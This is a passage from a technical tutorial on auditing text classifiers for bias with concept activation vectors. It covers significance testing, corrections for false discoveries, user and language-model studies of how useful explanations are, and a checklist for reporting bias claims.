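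$$P(\text{positive}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu\sqrt{N}}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $\mu = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, this is 54% for 100 examples and 84% for 10,000. With $\mu = 0$, it is 50% for any number of examples. If the final layer is linear, the score then jumps between 0 and 1.

Schnoor and colleagues point out that the usual remedy, averaging over many runs, leaves fewer examples for each vector when the total number is fixed. In the example above, one vector built from all 10,000 examples would give a score of 1 with 84% probability. A hundred vectors built from 100 examples each would average about 0.54, which looks neutral. The classifier, concept and data are the same in both cases, so a score means little unless the auditor reports how many examples went into each vector.

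### One direction for several groups

A single direction can also cancel out opposite effects. Suppose that texts about Muslims have an average representation of (1, 0), texts about Christians (0, 1) and other texts (0, 0), and that the gradient of the logit for "toxic" is (1, −1). An auditor defines the concept "mentions a religious group" with equal numbers of texts about Muslims and Christians. The difference of means is (0.5, 0.5), and the derivative along it is

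$$(1,-1)\cdot(0.5,\,0.5) = 0$$

The concept appears to have no influence, although the derivative is +1 for Muslims and −1 for Christians. Separate vectors for the two groups would reveal these opposite effects.

Wenkmann and Garreau mention Concept Activation Regions, which represent a concept by a region with a curved boundary instead of a single direction. Like Concept Gradient, these regions can help with non-linear concepts, but they wouldn't make the broad concept in this example more informative, because the classifier treats the two groups differently.

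### What a significance test establishes

The test against random concepts helps discard accidental results. In one layer of a network that Kim and colleagues examined, "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra". The test removed the vectors from this layer, and "striped" ranked first for all the vectors that passed.

TCAV's significance test usually keeps the same concept examples in each run and draws new random ones, so a significant result rules out only an accident in the random texts. A different set of concept examples could still give a different result. Random texts are also a weak control because they have nothing in common. A contrasting set of examples, as in a relative CAV, is a stricter control.

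Testing many combinations of concepts, layers and labels can also produce false discoveries. Suppose an auditor tests 20 concepts at 4 layers for 3 labels, and none of the concepts has any influence. With a threshold of 5%, the 240 tests will produce 12 significant results on average. Nicolson and colleagues used a threshold of 1% to reduce false discoveries, but 240 tests would still produce 2.4 on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 91%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous warning in neuroscience, where scans analyzed without a correction for multiple tests seemed to show brain activity in a dead salmon.

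Suppose an auditor tests 240 effects, of which 12 are real, and detects 10 of the real ones. At a 5% significance threshold, about 11 of the other 228 tests will also be significant by chance, so more than half of the reported biases will be false. A Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to about 0.02%, which removes nearly all the false results but also many weak real ones.

The procedure of Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) limits the expected share of false results among those reported. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

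$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share. The results up to rank $k$ then count as discoveries. Here are five invented p-values, with $q$ set to 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 |

The first three results pass. Four would pass without a correction, and only one would with Bonferroni. The auditor has to include every test in the correction, even those for concepts that looked unpromising and were left out of the report. The auditor also shouldn't count related results as separate evidence. Nicolson and colleagues found that a vector for "red" tends to point away from "blue" and "green", so a positive score for "woman" and a negative one for "man" may be a single finding.

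### Do people find biases with these explanations?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained faulty image classifiers. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of one age group, so that the network learned to recognise the tag. TCAV detected the tag when they tested for it. It also detected a striped pattern, but not a blurred background. When they tested only other concepts, the faulty network's scores did not differ significantly from a normal network's.

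They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier. Some participants had been warned that the classifier might rely on spurious signals. Their median rating for the faulty classifier was 4 with no explanation, 2 with TCAV and 3 with each of two other kinds of explanation. Participants without this warning gave it a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three. The explanations therefore made the unwarned participants a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier.

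*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. But a person might not notice a difference that a statistical measure can detect. For text, the results from Adebayo and colleagues suggest that TCAV is better suited to testing for a suspected bias than to finding an unknown one, although nobody has shown that these results carry over to text classifiers.

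Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether people can use concept explanations of images. Their 125 participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, but only 56.8% when it used 32. With 8 concepts, they predicted the classifier's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for people who saw example images instead. Results varied so much between participants that this difference amounts to little or no advantage.

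### Do explanations help to predict a text classifier?

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar prediction test on text classifiers, with language models in place of people. The language model read a description of the task, the classifier's most important concepts and, in most versions, some texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicted the classifier's labels for new texts. One of the four classification tasks was to recognise ten occupations from Bias in Bios.

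When Poché and colleagues used real label names such as "surgeon", the explanations made no clear difference, apparently because the language model solved the task itself. The explanations clearly helped when they replaced those names with ones like "Class_0". The matrix factorisation used in *COCKATIEL* ranked first, while two older methods, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation.

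A follow-up paper, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the gains with anonymous labels. It tested an empty explanation that only names the class, such as "surgeon" for "Class_0". This explanation contains no information about how the classifier works, yet it beat every real method because it showed the language model what the anonymous labels meant. The real explanations may have helped for the same reason.

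With the real label names, explanations gave only small gains on three of the four language models. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the correct label would match it on the other half and score 0.5. Given only the label names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The texts the classifier got right can contribute at most 0.5, so the language models must have matched at least 40% of its errors without any information about it. The content of the explanation also made little difference. For a set of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described dentists with words like "teeth" and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor", and both scored 0.712.

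These language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations. *ConSim* also acknowledges that people might rank the methods differently. Feldhus and Kopf raise a related concern that when a language model tests a description of a neuron, a high score may reflect the model's skill rather than the quality of the description.

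A better test for bias would use pairs of biographies that differ only in gender and measure whether an explanation helps someone predict when the classifier's label changes. General knowledge about occupations would be little help in making that prediction.

### Why a clean result is weak evidence

A test can miss bias because it used a poor vector, the wrong layer or too few texts, or because the bias involves a concept that nobody tested. A probe can find information that the classifier never uses, and the scores in a concept bottleneck can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that explanations can also be manipulated to hide a model's reliance on protected attributes.

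How much a clean result means depends on how often the test would have detected a real bias. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a classifier has a bias of a certain size. If the test detects such a bias 60% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.30$$

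The auditor can estimate the detection rate by planting biases of known size, much as Adebayo and colleagues planted the hospital tag. The auditor trains copies of the classifier on the altered data and runs the same test on each. If the test misses a planted bias of 5 percentage points, a clean result for the real classifier can't rule out a bias of that size.

### What a bias claim should report

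A sound claim about a classifier's bias should include:

- the example texts that define the concept, and what else those texts have in common
- how the auditor built the vector or edited the texts, since averaged and trained vectors can disagree
- how accurately the vector detects the concept in texts from the intended setting, separately for each group
- results for a second set of examples and for several layers, including any that disagree
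- a comparison with a control set that has the same form and topic but lacks the concept
- the number of concepts, layers and labels tested, and the correction for multiple tests
- the change in the classifier's output, with its uncertainty, when only the concept changes
- for a clean result, the smallest planted bias that the test could detect
- why it would be unfair for the classifier to rely on this concept in this task
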